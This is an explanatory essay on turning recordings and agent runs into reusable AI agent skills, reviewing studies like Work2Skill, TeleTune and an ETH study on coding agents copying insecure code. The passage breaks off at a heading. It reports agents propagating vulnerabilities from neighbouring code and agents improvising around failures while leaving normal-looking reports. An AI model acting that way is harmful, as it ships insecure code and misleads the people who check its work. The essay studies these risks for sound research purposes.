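     ---
     ## Inputs
G    title, log_link, assignee

     ## Steps
R    1. Open the bug tracker and create a report.
R+G  2. Enter {title} as the title.
R+G  3. Add {log_link} as the link to the log.
R+G  4. Assign the report to {assignee}.
R+G  5. Set the label to "backend".
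R+G  6. Set the priority to "P2".
R    7. Save the report.

     ## Check
G    Reopen the report and confirm that all five
     fields are correct.
```

Only steps 1 and 7 come entirely from the recording. The description is a guess because the developer started recording after the test had failed, so the model had to infer from the log link what prompted the report. The check is a guess because the recording ended when the developer saved the report. Steps 5 and 6 are the easiest guesses to miss in a review because the developer remembers choosing "backend" and "P2" and both lines look right. Missing steps are even harder to notice. The skill doesn't search for duplicates, and it has nothing to stop an agent from publishing a security hole.

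A sentence of narration could fix several of these lines. Suppose the developer had said, "Test failures are always P2, they go to whoever is on call, and security problems go privately to the security team." The priority would no longer be a guess, though the label still would be. In step 4, the agent could get the assignee from the on-call schedule instead of needing it as an input, and the description could exclude security problems.

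Claude shows the user a proposal card before it saves anything. The user can expand the card to read the skill, then save or dismiss it. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude instead proposes changes to that skill, and the card shows which one. Codex drafts a skill that the user can inspect, edit or ask Codex to refine.

Updates to a skill need as careful a review as new skills do. Suppose the developer later records a report about a website failure and chooses the label "frontend", where the first recording used "backend". Together, the two recordings show that the label is a parameter. But an update that only replaced "backend" with "frontend" would match the latest recording and mislabel the next server bug.

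### Giving the skill a structure

A fluent summary of a recording can leave out exactly what an agent needs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-to-Skill*, argue that summaries keep what is prominent in a trace, while a skill also has to preserve conditions, checks and ways to recover from errors, which may appear only rarely. They propose writing the skill first in a structured form called Skill-IR:

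Skill = (R, W + S + A)

R is the routing header, which determines when the agent should select the skill. W is the workflow, a set of steps with links showing the order they can follow. S is the semantics, which explains each step's purpose, how to make decisions during it and what counts as success. A stands for attachments, which include tools, templates, constraints and checks. In the bug report example, W would contain a branch between the public tracker and the security team, S would explain how to recognise a security hole, and A would include access to the tracker and the check on the saved fields.

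The structure makes some omissions visible. If a workflow has no branches, a reviewer can ask whether the task really has no exceptions, a question that is easy to forget when reading a list of steps. But the workflow will still lack any exception that nobody has shown or described.

Zhang and colleagues' method drafts a skill from each path through the traces, then merges the steps that the paths share and reconciles the branches. It removes redundant steps but tries to keep approvals, checks and instructions for undoing changes. The researchers tested it on 70 existing skills. They listed the possible paths through those with several steps, collected ten traces or real interactions for each path, and measured how closely the rebuilt skills' behaviour matched that of the originals. The method scored 10.5% better than approaches based on summarising or prompting. The test shows that organising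 a skill by its shared steps and branches helps when the traces cover every branch, but a person who records one ordinary bug captures only one of those branches.

### Tracing each claim to evidence

A stricter system makes the model cite its evidence for each line. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the company Zep, which learns from agents' runs rather than users' recordings. The trace of each run includes the task's outcome and how strongly that outcome was verified. Only successful runs verified independently of the agent's own report, for example by a test suite or an authorised person, can support a new skill.

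A model in the Reflector role proposes a skill or an edit and cites the recorded events that support each claim. It also replaces names, identifiers and other run-specific values with placeholders. Ordinary code checks that the cited events exist, and a model in the Curator role rejects changes that those events don't support. An edit can alter only the fields that the new evidence supports, and old versions remain available. Human reviewers can see the evidence for each field, while agents get a SKILL.md without the citations.

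A citation can prove that the developer chose P2, but not that P2 is the rule. The Curator, which is also a language model, would therefore still have to judge what the bug report shows. Zep applies extra checks to a skill based on only one successful task. The procedure can't keep identifiers from that task, and the skill can apply only to the tools and environments in the evidence. These checks would remove last month's log link, but could easily miss a priority that looks like an ordinary setting. A citation requirement also can't supply the missing security exception. The skill has a field for when not to use it, but that field can stay empty if the evidence contains nothing to put there.

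Zep also gives more weight in searches to skills with a better record. The weight is

w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

where n is the number of separate tasks that support the skill, t is the number of later uses with a verified outcome, s is how many of those succeeded, and k sets how much the original evidence counts. With k = 4, a skill from one task starts at 0.5. Four verified successes would raise it to 0.75, and four failures would lower it to 0.25. A separate trust score is more cautious. It uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate, so three successes out of three give only 44%, and ten out of ten give 72%.

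Once a skill passes the checks, Zep adds it by default without waiting for a person to approve it. Chalef and colleagues chose this so that the skill could help on the next run. A bad skill may therefore have to fail before its ranking falls, so one that publishes security holes might be discovered only after it has done so.

In their experiments, a strong model did a set of tasks, and skills compiled from its verified successes were given to three weaker models for the same tasks. Pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points, with most of the gain on tasks the strong model had solved. The main tests did not measure whether the skills worked on new tasks, which is what a user needs from a recording.

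### Learning without a stated goal

An ordinary activity log is harder to turn into a skill than a deliberate recording, because the system has to work out what the person was trying to do. A deliberate recording has a start, an end and usually a stated purpose. A log may have none of these, and the person may switch between several jobs. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes describe an optional Mac feature, Computer History, which records this kind of activity so that ChatGPT and Codex can refer to it later.

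*TeleTune* (Chen, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a skill helps a model predict what people did. A language model first infers a goal from each log and drafts workflows, using placeholders for values that vary. It then steps through the logs, predicting each action. When a prediction is wrong, the system puts the recorded action into the history so that the rest of the log can still provide useful tests. The model examines the first error in each log and proposes edits to the workflows or to a separate set of rules for individual decisions. The system keeps a batch of edits only if they improve predictions on other logs.

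In one log, a user set up a filter on the "assigned to" field, left the value empty and clicked Run. The model had predicted that the user would enter a name. TeleTune turned this one wrong prediction into a rule to run the filter without guessing a value when the needed one is missing. Testing on other logs gives some protection against turning one person's accident into a rule. However, the edits are tested together as a batch, so a bad edit could pass if the others help enough.

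Prediction accuracy can also be a misleading measure of performance, as it was for de Haan and colleagues' Pong player. But in one run by Chen and colleagues on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, success on the simpler tasks rose from 74.1% to 92.3% as prediction improved.

Across WorkArena's simple and compound tasks, TeleTune averaged 77.1%, 6.7 percentage points above the best alternative. On live websites it reached 80.6%, a lead of 7.7 points. When the researchers mixed different tasks together in the WorkArena logs, TeleTune's average fell to 68.5% at the highest level of mixing. The agent also saw up to eight relevant logs while doing each task, so the written skills don't account for the whole gain. TeleTune had hundreds of successful logs to learn from and to test its edits on. Someone with one recording has no others to test against, but can tell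 the agent what the goal was.

### Loading the skill for a new task

Claude initially sees only a skill's name and description. It reads the SKILL.md instructions if the skill seems relevant, and opens reference files only if it needs them. This saves space in the context window, but an exception that appears only in the instructions can't stop Claude from selecting the skill. Claude might still notice the exception after loading the file, but putting it in the description also lets Claude notice it beforehand.

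Anthropic recommends trying several prompts that should trigger a new skill and revising its description if Claude doesn't use the skill. For the bug report, it would also make sense to try a prompt about a security hole and check that Claude doesn't use the skill, because testing only ordinary failures wouldn't show whether Claude applies it too broadly.

The same file can work in more than one agent. According to Chalef and colleagues, Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. In October 2026 it handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. *Record and Replay* (2026), a commentator's blog post, counts more than 30 products that have adopted it, and suggests that a teammate could use a skill recorded in Codex on a Mac with Claude Code on Linux. The teammate's agent would still need suitable tools. A skill that depends on clicking through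 a Mac application won't run on Linux, even if the agent there can read the file.

### Carrying out and checking the steps

To use a skill in Codex, the user starts a new conversation, asks for the skill and supplies the values that are different this time. Codex can use screen control, browser actions, plugins that connect it to other software, or a combination of these. It might therefore file the bug report through a plugin without opening the page where the developer recorded the task.

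OmegaUse-SOP follows the recording more closely. Its Execute module gives the model the current screen and the information for one step at a time, because procedures can run to hundreds of steps and loading them all at once would make the agent less accurate. The model chooses an action, and the software carries it out. The system then compares the new screen with the one from the demonstration, and the model decides whether to continue. The system allows harmless differences, such as in the time or cursor position, and a person can step in when something looks wrong.

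This check can catch a failed click early, but the recorded screen doesn't always show the right result for the new task. A new bug report, for instance, should have a different title from the recorded one. A completion check needs to compare the saved report with what the user wants now.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on five tasks in PVsyst, a program for designing solar power systems. The tasks included importing weather data, setting the angle of the panels and running a simulation. Three models attempted them with only the user's instructions, and then with skills based on human demonstrations. Domain experts judged the results, and a task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

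| Model | Without a skill | With a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Without the Reason module, Qwen3-VL passed only two of the five tasks, even though it still had the low-level recording. This fits the idea that an agent needs information about what each click was for.

The results are encouraging, but five tasks in one program are too few to establish how reliable the system is. Counting only the best of three attempts also hides many failures. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a model would pass a given task 87.5% of the time and all five tasks 51% of the time. If that chance were 70%, all three models would get perfect scores about 66% of the time. People also added rules and parameters to the skills, and an expert wrote some of the rules after watching models fail. The comparison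 therefore measures the whole process of recording, correcting and configuring a skill, not the contribution of the recording alone.

### Replay by an agent and by a macro

If the tracker moves its Save button, a simple macro clicks on whatever is now in the old position. An agent can look for the button instead. If the tracker has renamed the "backend" label to "server", the agent may well work out that the two labels mean the same thing.

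However, the agent could choose "backend-archive" and carry on. A macro that can't find its target often stops or makes an obvious error, whereas an agent may find another way to finish and leave a report that looks normal. Two runs of the same skill can also take different routes, such as the tracker's web form and its plugin. If the form fills in a default that the plugin doesn't, the reports may differ even though the developer gave the agent the same values.

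Small error rates add up over a long procedure. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake 82% of the time. For 200 steps, that falls to 13%. Checks along the way can improve these odds, but each one takes time and can be wrong.

Some steps don't need this flexibility. A skill can include a script, so the developer could have the agent decide whether a failure belongs in the public tracker and then run the script to fill in and submit the report. The script would handle the same inputs the same way each time. Like a macro, it could break when the tracker changes, but for a public report, stopping with an error is often better than improvising.

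## Experiments on whether demonstrations help

Several research groups have tested agents on the same tasks with and without a demonstration. The agents usually did better with one, sometimes much better. But most of the experiments favored demonstrations, because the examples were successful and closely matched the test tasks, and the agent seldom had to work out whether to use them.

### Skills made from 350 recordings

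*Work2Skill* (2026) comes closest to what Codex and Claude now offer, because its agents learned from recordings that people made to teach them. Its recorder puts the screen video, clicks and typing on a single timeline. Where the software allows, it also saves the accessibility tree, the structured description of on-screen controls that screen readers use. A click is then labeled with the control it hit, such as "push button - Calendar", whereas OmegaUse-SOP has to infer the control from the image.

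The recordings cover 350 tasks and last about 8.5 hours. Sixty-four tasks come from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal and office chores such as booking a flight. The other 286 come from OSWorld-Verified, which covers a broader range of desktop and web applications. The researchers left out tasks that nobody could complete, and discarded recordings that skipped a key step or ended in the wrong state. Recordings that people make of their own work aren't screened this way, so the results probably overstate how well ordinary recordings work.

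An agent then turns each recording into a skill. It reads the task instruction and the log of actions, and decides which screenshots and stretches of video to look at. If a click is ambiguous, it can check the screenshot and then a later frame to see what changed. It can also go back to the recording after drafting the skill. In one example, GPT-5.5 viewed 22 images and sampled a two-and-a-half-minute video twice. An automatic check confirms that the skill file has the right format, but nobody runs the skill at this stage, so a wrong step can go unnoticed.

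The researchers pasted each skill into the prompt of an agent that could not see the recording. They tested four models, each using skills it had written itself, and compared them with the same models given only the task. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

| Model | MyPCBench, without → with skill | OSWorld subset, without → with skill | Altered MyPCBench tasks, without → with skill |
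|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 → 85.3 | 74.5 → 82.0 | 73.5 → 81.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 81.5 → 86.2 | 79.2 → 82.3 | 83.3 → 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38.4 → 44.6 | 32.5 → 36.4 | 42.9 → 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 → 34.1 | 27.5 → 33.4 | 27.8 → 36.3 |

The skills raised scores by 4.67 to 10.54 points on MyPCBench and by 3.11 to 7.50 points on the OSWorld subset. The gains are less consistent if we count only the tasks that an agent completed perfectly. GPT-5.5's count rose from 15 to 31 of the 64 MyPCBench tasks, but Opus 4.8's rose only from 27 to 32, and from 223 to 227 of the 286 OSWorld tasks. A difference of four or five tasks could easily be luck. Luck is less likely to explain all eight comparisons, although they are not independent because the models attempted the same tasks. Opus 4.8 started highest and gained least on both benchmarks, so the stronger models released since may gain even less.

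The first two tests are limited because the agent faced the same task that was recorded, whereas a user who records a bug report wants help with the next bug. The researchers therefore wrote a variant of each MyPCBench task. For example, they changed a Friday evening flight to New York with a seat on the left to a Tuesday morning flight to Philadelphia with a seat on the right. The models reused their original skills unchanged and scored 3.93 to 8.64 points higher than they did with no skill.

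With the skill, GPT-5.5's perfect runs rose from 24 to 30 on the altered tasks and from 15 to 31 on the originals. The gain was smaller on the altered tasks mainly because the model did better on them without the skill. The similar totals with the skill suggest that the skills contained more than the details of one recorded case, although the altered tasks may also have been a little easier.

Every altered task used the same application that the person had recorded. A skill learned on one airline's website might be no use on another's, and the test doesn't show what happens when an example goes out of date. The prompt also helped by describing the skills as advice, putting the user's current instruction first and warning the agent not to assume that recorded values still applied. Without that warning, an agent might copy more literally.

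### The same recordings, written up differently

How a recording is turned into text also matters. The researchers gave the same demonstrations to two earlier systems, ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial, and pasted the resulting text into the same prompt. ShowUI-Aloha's text was a list of the recorded actions in order. On the OSWorld subset, all four models scored 0.3 to 2.7 points lower with this list than with no help. Demo2Tutorial's text read more like a manual and did better, but not as well as the skills. The comparison is a bit unfair to both systems, because the researchers removed the images from Demo2Tutorial's tutorials and the notes on reasoning and expected results from ShowUI-Aloha's steps.

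One example shows what a bare list can miss. The user wanted the agent to book a table for ten at a restaurant called Cotogna, but to look at three alternatives and save the best two as favourites before confirming. With text from either earlier system, GPT-5.5 booked the table correctly but didn't finish the work on the alternatives, and scored 55 out of 100. With the skill from *Work2Skill*, it scored 100. The skill included instructions to deal with the alternatives before confirming, then check both the booking and the saved favourites. A completion check of the booking alone would have passed all three runs.

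It also matters which model writes the skill. When Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, used skills written by GPT-5.5, its MyPCBench score rose by 12.39 points, compared with 9.84 when it used its own. Qwen's skills raised GPT-5.5's average by only 1.08 points, though the number of tasks it completed perfectly rose from 15 to 25. It therefore makes sense to have a strong model write a skill that a cheaper model will use many times. However, even with GPT-5.5's skills, Qwen scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5.

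The researchers also removed parts of the recording to find out which ones the writer needed. Without the still images linked to individual actions, GPT-5.5's skills scored 10.63 points lower and were no better than having no skill, even though the writer still had the full video and could have looked at any frame. Without the input logs and the click markings on the images, the number of perfectly completed tasks fell from 31 to 17. A written list of labelled actions was more useful than the video alone, but neither matched the full recording. These results come from one model on 64 tasks, so the exact ranking of the parts may not hold elsewhere. They do suggest that a recorder should save an image at each action rather than rely on the model to find the right moment in a video.

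An agent told to inspect the evidence in a fixed order also wrote worse skills. They scored 3.97 points lower than skills from an agent that chose how to inspect it, though the second agent used 12.7% more tokens.

### Grouping the steps

Xing and colleagues at MIT isolated the effect of layout by keeping the recorded actions identical and changing only how they appeared on the page. Their agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, edited Google Slides presentations. It attempted each of 85 tasks three times under each of five conditions, for 1,275 runs in total.

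In the first condition, the agent had only the written request. In the second, it also had a flat, numbered list of actions, such as clicking on the title, pressing Ctrl+B and typing "36". The third grouped the actions under named subgoals, such as "Apply bold formatting", and added the type of each subgoal, the state of the slide before and after it, and parameter labels. The fourth kept the subgoals and their types but left out the slide states and parameter labels. The fifth used the flat list with a type label on every step.

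Forty-three of the requests were vague, such as "make this slide look more professional". The agent passed a request if it succeeded in at least two of the three runs. It passed 76.7% of the vague requests with no demonstration, 86.0% with either flat list and 90.7% with either grouped version. The demonstrations helped most when they contained a trick that the model didn't come up with on its own. When asked to add a question-and-answer slide at the end, the agent succeeded once in three attempts without a demonstration. With a demonstration, it learned the shortcut for a new slide and succeeded every time.

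With the grouped version, six tasks changed from fail to pass and none changed from pass to fail. If demonstrations made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all six going the same way would then be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3.1%, which is the reported p-value. A second test, which used all the individual runs, gave 3.4%. This is reasonable evidence that a grouped demonstration helped this model with these vague requests. But the result is fragile, because one more task changing from pass to fail would have raised the first p-value to 12.5%.

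The evidence that grouping is better than a flat list is much weaker. The two formats differ on just two of the 43 vague tasks. Grouping did better on both, but one format or the other would win both half the time by chance. Compared with no demonstration, the flat list won the same six tasks as grouping but lost two others (p = 0.289). Only grouping's improvement over no demonstration is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that flat lists don't help. The agent succeeded in 102 of 129 runs with no demonstration, 110 with the flat list and 113 with the fully annotated groups, so most of the gain came from having a demonstration at all.

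Xing and colleagues also conclude that grouping never hurts. Grouping never changed a vague task from a pass to a fail, but five vague tasks succeeded in one fewer run than they did without a demonstration. I would still group the steps, since software can do it automatically and it plausibly helps the agent tell similar changes apart. In one task, the flat list mixed changes to the title with changes to the subtitle, and the agent confused them.

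The parameter labels, which mark what may change in a demonstration, made no measurable difference. But this was a weak test of whether they prevent over-literal copying, because each demonstration showed the same task that the agent was about to attempt, so little had to change. The bug report would be a better test, since its title, link and assignee change every time.

The written request was precise in the other 42 tasks, and the agent passed between 85.7% and 88.1% of them in every condition. Demonstrations still changed the results of individual tasks. The agent passed three tasks only when it had a demonstration. It passed two others without one but failed them with all four demonstration formats, even though the request was precise, because the recording contained colours or coordinates that did not fit it. Marking the parameters did not fix either task.

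### Choosing which past runs to show

An agent that has worked for someone for months may have hundreds of old runs to learn from, but only a few will fit in its context. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose them. The examples it used were the agent's own successful runs, so the results apply only indirectly to recordings.

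The tests used AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and the like, which an agent operates by writing code. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, first solved over 95% of the practice tasks, with several attempts where necessary, and a program kept only the correct solutions. GPT-4o then attempted 168 new tasks with different examples in its prompt.

| Example shown | Tasks solved | Tasks solved in repeated runs | Scenarios with all three versions solved |
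|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% |
| One fixed example, written by a person | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% |
| One past run, picked at random | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| The most similar past run | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% |
| Two past runs, chosen as a pair | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% |

Even a random past run raised the share of solved tasks by 24 points. It could hardly have taught the agent how to do the particular task, so it probably taught the agent how the apps work. Choosing the most similar run added only another five points to that share, but nearly 14 points to the share of tasks that the agent could solve repeatedly, which is more useful for a workflow that somebody wants to hand over. The last column is also close to what a user needs from a skill, because the three versions of a scenario are the same kind of job with different details.

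Choosing two runs as a pair means looking for examples that together cover the steps of the new task, even if neither is the closest match. This scored 65.8%, against 64.9% for taking the two most similar runs, a difference of only one or two tasks.

Whole runs are expensive to use as examples because the agent rereads them at every step. Each additional run adds roughly 100,000 tokens to a task, and using two instead of one raised the average cost by 40%. Gupta and colleagues also tried short excerpts, choosing new ones at each step to match the agent's current reasoning and removing them afterwards. These cost very little and generally helped, but they added nothing when the agent had the best pair of full runs.

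Only some of the gains carried over to harder tasks that involved apps missing from the examples. On those tasks, the best pair beat the fixed, human-written example by 5 points, compared with 15 on the standard tasks.

A successful run can still be a bad example. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) let agents build a library of their own successful runs. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the success rate rose from 73% with a small set of human examples to 89%. It also rose from 75% to 79% on database queries and from 55% to 64% on a game about combining ingredients. But some of the runs marked as successful led to failures when the agent used them as examples, because the agent had made bad decisions in them and still got the right result.

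Sarukkai and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each run on how often the agent succeeded at later tasks when it consulted that run. Keeping only the best-scoring run for each practice task raised the result on the ingredients game from 64% to 72%, but made little difference on the household chores. This method needs many later tasks. A developer with one recording of a bug report can't tell from the finished report whether an odd step was necessary, harmless or lucky.

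### Demonstrations for writing code

Early coding agents had a demonstration in their standard prompt. *SWE-agent* (2024) described an agent that fixed bugs in real Python projects using commands designed for language models. Its prompt could include a worked example of how to use those commands. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent fixed 54 of 300 bugs (18.0%) with the example and 49 (16.3%) without it. A simpler agent that used an ordinary command line gained more from an example, improving from 7.3% to 11.0%.

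The example taught the model how to use its tools, and it helped less when the tools were easier to use. Removing the special editing command lowered the success rate to 10.3%, a much larger drop than removing the demonstration caused. Current models use a command line fluently, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. A demonstration today has to teach the model something it doesn't already know, such as a team's conventions.

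*Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a system that uses a developer's recent edits to predict what they will change next. TRACE first checks whether an edit fits a known pattern, such as renaming a variable or changing the arguments a function accepts. If it does, TRACE uses the code editor's built-in analysis tools to find the other affected places. Otherwise, one model scans the project for lines that probably need to change, and another writes the new code. TRACE also uses the suggestions the developer accepts to make its next predictions.

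The difficult part is deciding how far an edit should spread. In one real change to a database project, a developer replaced the variable `cap` with `maxChunkSize` on a single line. The developer only wanted a different value in that place, though the edit looked like the start of a renaming. Renaming the variable everywhere would have been overgeneralising, and would have broken other code. Liu and colleagues tested whether their system could tell such cases apart. When it ran every analysis tool after every edit, only 22% of the calls found another edit that the developer had made. A model trained to choose when to call the tools raised that to 92%, and still caught 95% of the useful opportunities. A general-purpose agent could not be expected to do nearly as well from one example, because this model learned from thousands of past changes and had only a few patterns to recognise.

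The researchers trained and tested TRACE on about 38,000 changes from 678 projects in five programming languages. They then replayed 500 of the changes one edit at a time. TRACE's first suggestion had both the right location and the right code 25.7% of the time, compared with 24.2% for Cursor, a popular AI code editor. TRACE was much better at following a change into other files, which accounted for 38% of its correct suggestions and 9% of Cursor's. The replay was easier than real work in one respect, because a simulated programmer entered the correct edit after every prediction, which kept mistakes from building up.

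Liu and colleagues also gave 24 computer science students three editing tasks. Eight used TRACE, eight used Cursor and eight used CoEdPilot, an earlier research system. Every participant received the first edit as a hint. The table gives the average time in minutes.

| Task | TRACE | CoEdPilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 similar edits in 5 files | 3.7 | 5.5 | 16.1 |
| 9 connected edits in 2 files | 9.7 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
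| 5 edits in 1 file | 4.9 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

Learning from an edit helped when the hard part was finding the other places to change. When all the changes were in one file, Cursor could suggest them quickly or rewrite the whole file at once. The researchers analysed the times with a test meant for paired measurements, although different people used each tool, so the p-values deserve less weight than the size of the time differences. Cursor has also changed a great deal since the version the students used, 0.46.

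The study gives little evidence of how much the example edit contributed. Everyone worked with an AI tool, and the students had a detailed written description of every task. The replay also gave TRACE the developer's description of the change. To separate the effect of the example from that of the written descriptions, the researchers would have had to test one without the other.

The videos also showed that more than 92% of the students came to trust their tool after a few correct predictions in the warm-up, and then became less careful about what they accepted. Experience with programming or AI tools made no difference. When the code later failed its tests, the students spent a long time rechecking suggestions they had accepted. The owner of a skill that handles its first few bug reports perfectly could become less careful in the same way.

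### When showing beats telling

None of these experiments asked people to teach the same workflow once by recording it and once by writing it down. In *Work2Skill*, the agent without a skill had only the original request, while the agent that wrote the skill had that request and the recording. The gains therefore show the value of adding a demonstration to a short instruction. A carefully written page of instructions might have worked as well or better.

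*SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills, which are written instructions, that people had selected for them. On three leading combinations of model and software, these skills raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. When the agents instead had to write their own skills before starting, with nothing to learn from, their pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some of the skills they wrote contained errors stated as fact. In other cases, the agent never found the skill it had written, or used up so much effort writing it that too little was left for the task.

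So the models gained a lot from procedural knowledge that came from outside, and couldn't reliably produce it themselves. A recording is one way to get that knowledge from a person. We can't tell which method works better by comparing these gains with those from recordings, because the tasks, models and scoring were all different.

The MIT results suggest that a demonstration helps when the person knows a route that the model doesn't and the request doesn't mention it. For the bug report, a recording is a good way to teach an agent which of the tracker's many forms the team uses and in what order to fill it in. A rule such as "test failures are always P2" is easier to state in words.

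### When the skill should not apply

In nearly all of these experiments, the agent received an example that a person or a search program had already matched to the task. *Work2Skill* always put the right skill into the prompt, so it didn't test whether an agent would pick the right skill or ignore a wrong one.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) removed that help in stages, using 84 of the SkillsBench tasks. It first told the agents to load the right skills, then let them decide whether to load any, and then mixed in irrelevant skills. Performance dropped substantially over these stages, even though the right skills were always available. In the hardest versions, the agents had to search a collection of about 34,000 skills. Loading skills more readily did not lead to better results for the Kimi model, which loaded them in 86% of cases when given the choice.

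Those agents lost out mostly by failing to benefit from a useful skill. There is less evidence about the opposite mistake, following a skill where it does harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports that in an earlier version of SkillsBench, agents did worse with skills than without them on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop, 39.3 percentage points, occurred where the model already did well on its own and the skill gave it conflicting advice.

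One of the altered tasks in Work2Skill comes close to testing this directly. The person in the recording moved an unfinished tax return to the review stage, but in the altered task the agent was asked to look up a return from an earlier year and change nothing. An agent that followed the recorded steps too closely would make a change the user had ruled out. But the published averages combine this task with 63 others, most of which only called for different values.

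A better test would include many cases where following the skill is wrong. In the bug report example, researchers could mix ordinary test failures with security holes and network glitches, then count how many reports the agent filed that it shouldn't have. They would need to score side effects as well as results. AppWorld already does this by failing any run that changes something the task didn't call for.

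## Experiments on copying flaws and misconduct

Nearly all the examples in those experiments were sound, because the researchers had checked them. Other researchers have planted flaws in examples to find out whether agents pick up things that nobody meant to teach. The flaws range from missing safety checks to reckless advice and cheating. The examples in these studies were code in a repository, text in a prompt or the work of other agents, never recordings of a person at work.

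### Security holes in neighbouring code

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) of ETH Zurich gave agents the same tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was. The basic prompt didn't mention the existing code or ask for security.

In 96 of the tasks, the agent had to write a new backend application, the part of a web service that runs on the server. These tasks covered 24 applications, such as a service that stores and fills in text templates, with one task per application for each of four programming languages. Up to five finished applications sat in neighbouring folders, and the new one didn't depend on them. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of each neighbour and checked that both worked. They also ran every task with no neighbours. An attempt succeeded if the new application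 passed its functional tests and withstood a set of real attacks, such as attempts to read files outside the permitted folder.

Insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with no neighbours. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each of the three agents made 288 attempts per condition, so a 3.4-point drop means about ten fewer successes. Chance could explain much of the drop for any one agent, but it is less likely to explain a drop in all three. Secure neighbours raised the rate by 4.4 points on average, mostly because GPT-5.6 Sol gained 9.0.

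The researchers also built 20 pairs of tasks from five open-source C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Each pair was based on a past memory-safety bug, which lets a program read or write outside the memory it should use. The researchers removed the code where the bug had been and asked the agent to fill the gap from a short description that didn't mention the bug. Similar code elsewhere in the project followed a secure pattern in one version of the task and an insecure pattern in the other. If the finished project compiled, the researchers ran it on an input known to trigger the original bug.

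Agents' success rates were on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points across five agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, succeeding in 91 of 100 attempts when the similar code was secure and 42 when it was insecure.

In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete a function in OpenSC, a smart card program, that adds two bytes to the end of a file path. In both the secure and insecure versions of the task, Sol found a nearly identical function for another type of card in the project and copied the relevant block. In the secure version, that block first checked whether there was room for two more bytes, so Sol's copy did too, and the program handled the test input safely. In the insecure version, the check was missing and the program crashed. Sol seems to have succeeded in the secure version because it found better code to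 copy, not because it was more careful.

### Why the two averages have different baselines

The 3.4 points are the difference between bad examples and no examples, while the 35.4 points are the difference between bad examples and good ones, so the figures don't show that copying is ten times worse in C and C++. An agent can't fill a gap in a large project without using the surrounding code, and the researchers found no clean way to define a neutral version of that code. The 35.4 points combine the harm done by bad examples with the benefit of good ones, in unknown proportions. For the backend tasks, the difference between bad and good examples was 7.8 points, and more than half of it came from the benefit of secure neighbouring code.

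The difference between 7.8 and 35.4 is still large. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copy more when they need the existing code to do the task. The choice of tasks probably contributed too. The researchers kept only bugs with similar code elsewhere in the same project, and confirmed by hand that this code performed a similar operation. That selection makes sense in a study of copying, but it means that 35.4 points isn't an estimate of how much bad code matters in ordinary work.

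Agents don't always read the existing code. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents that worked on the same repository over several requests read 83.6% of the relevant code on the first request but only 35.4% by the fifth. Even supplying the full source of earlier work barely increased reuse. An agent that ignores the existing code avoids copying its bugs but also misses the team's conventions.

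The agents in the ETH study mostly copied flaws that fitted the task. An agent that saw passwords stored badly, for example, became more likely to store passwords badly. When the neighbouring applications had only kinds of security hole that couldn't occur in the new application, the results changed little and in no consistent direction, so insecure examples didn't make the agents careless in general.

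### Telling agents to match or to be careful

People who point an agent to an example usually want the new work done the same way. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of asking for this by telling agents to follow the existing structure and code style. On the backend tasks, the instruction doubled GLM 5.3's drop with insecure neighbours, from 4.5 to 9.0 points, but also increased the benefit of secure neighbours. On the C and C++ tasks, the gap between secure and insecure code widened for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points. Anthropic's advice to name a file for new code to match therefore works well only if that file is secure.

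Warning agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it helped, but didn't solve the problem. The warning narrowed the gap for all five agents on the C and C++ tasks. On the backend tasks, it removed Claude Opus 5's drop and reduced GLM 5.3's, but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's. With the warning, agents also gained less from secure neighbours than when they were told to follow the existing style. It seems to have made them rely less on existing code in general, without making them much better at telling good code from bad.

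A general reminder to follow security best practices also raised success rates. With that reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 100 attempts at the C and C++ tasks when the similar code was secure, but in only 68 when it was insecure. With either kind of warning, the five agents' success rates were still 11 to 32 points lower when the similar code was insecure. A more specific instruction, such as to check the path length before adding to it, would presumably work better, but a user who knew enough to write it could fix the example instead.

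### Recognising a flaw after copying it

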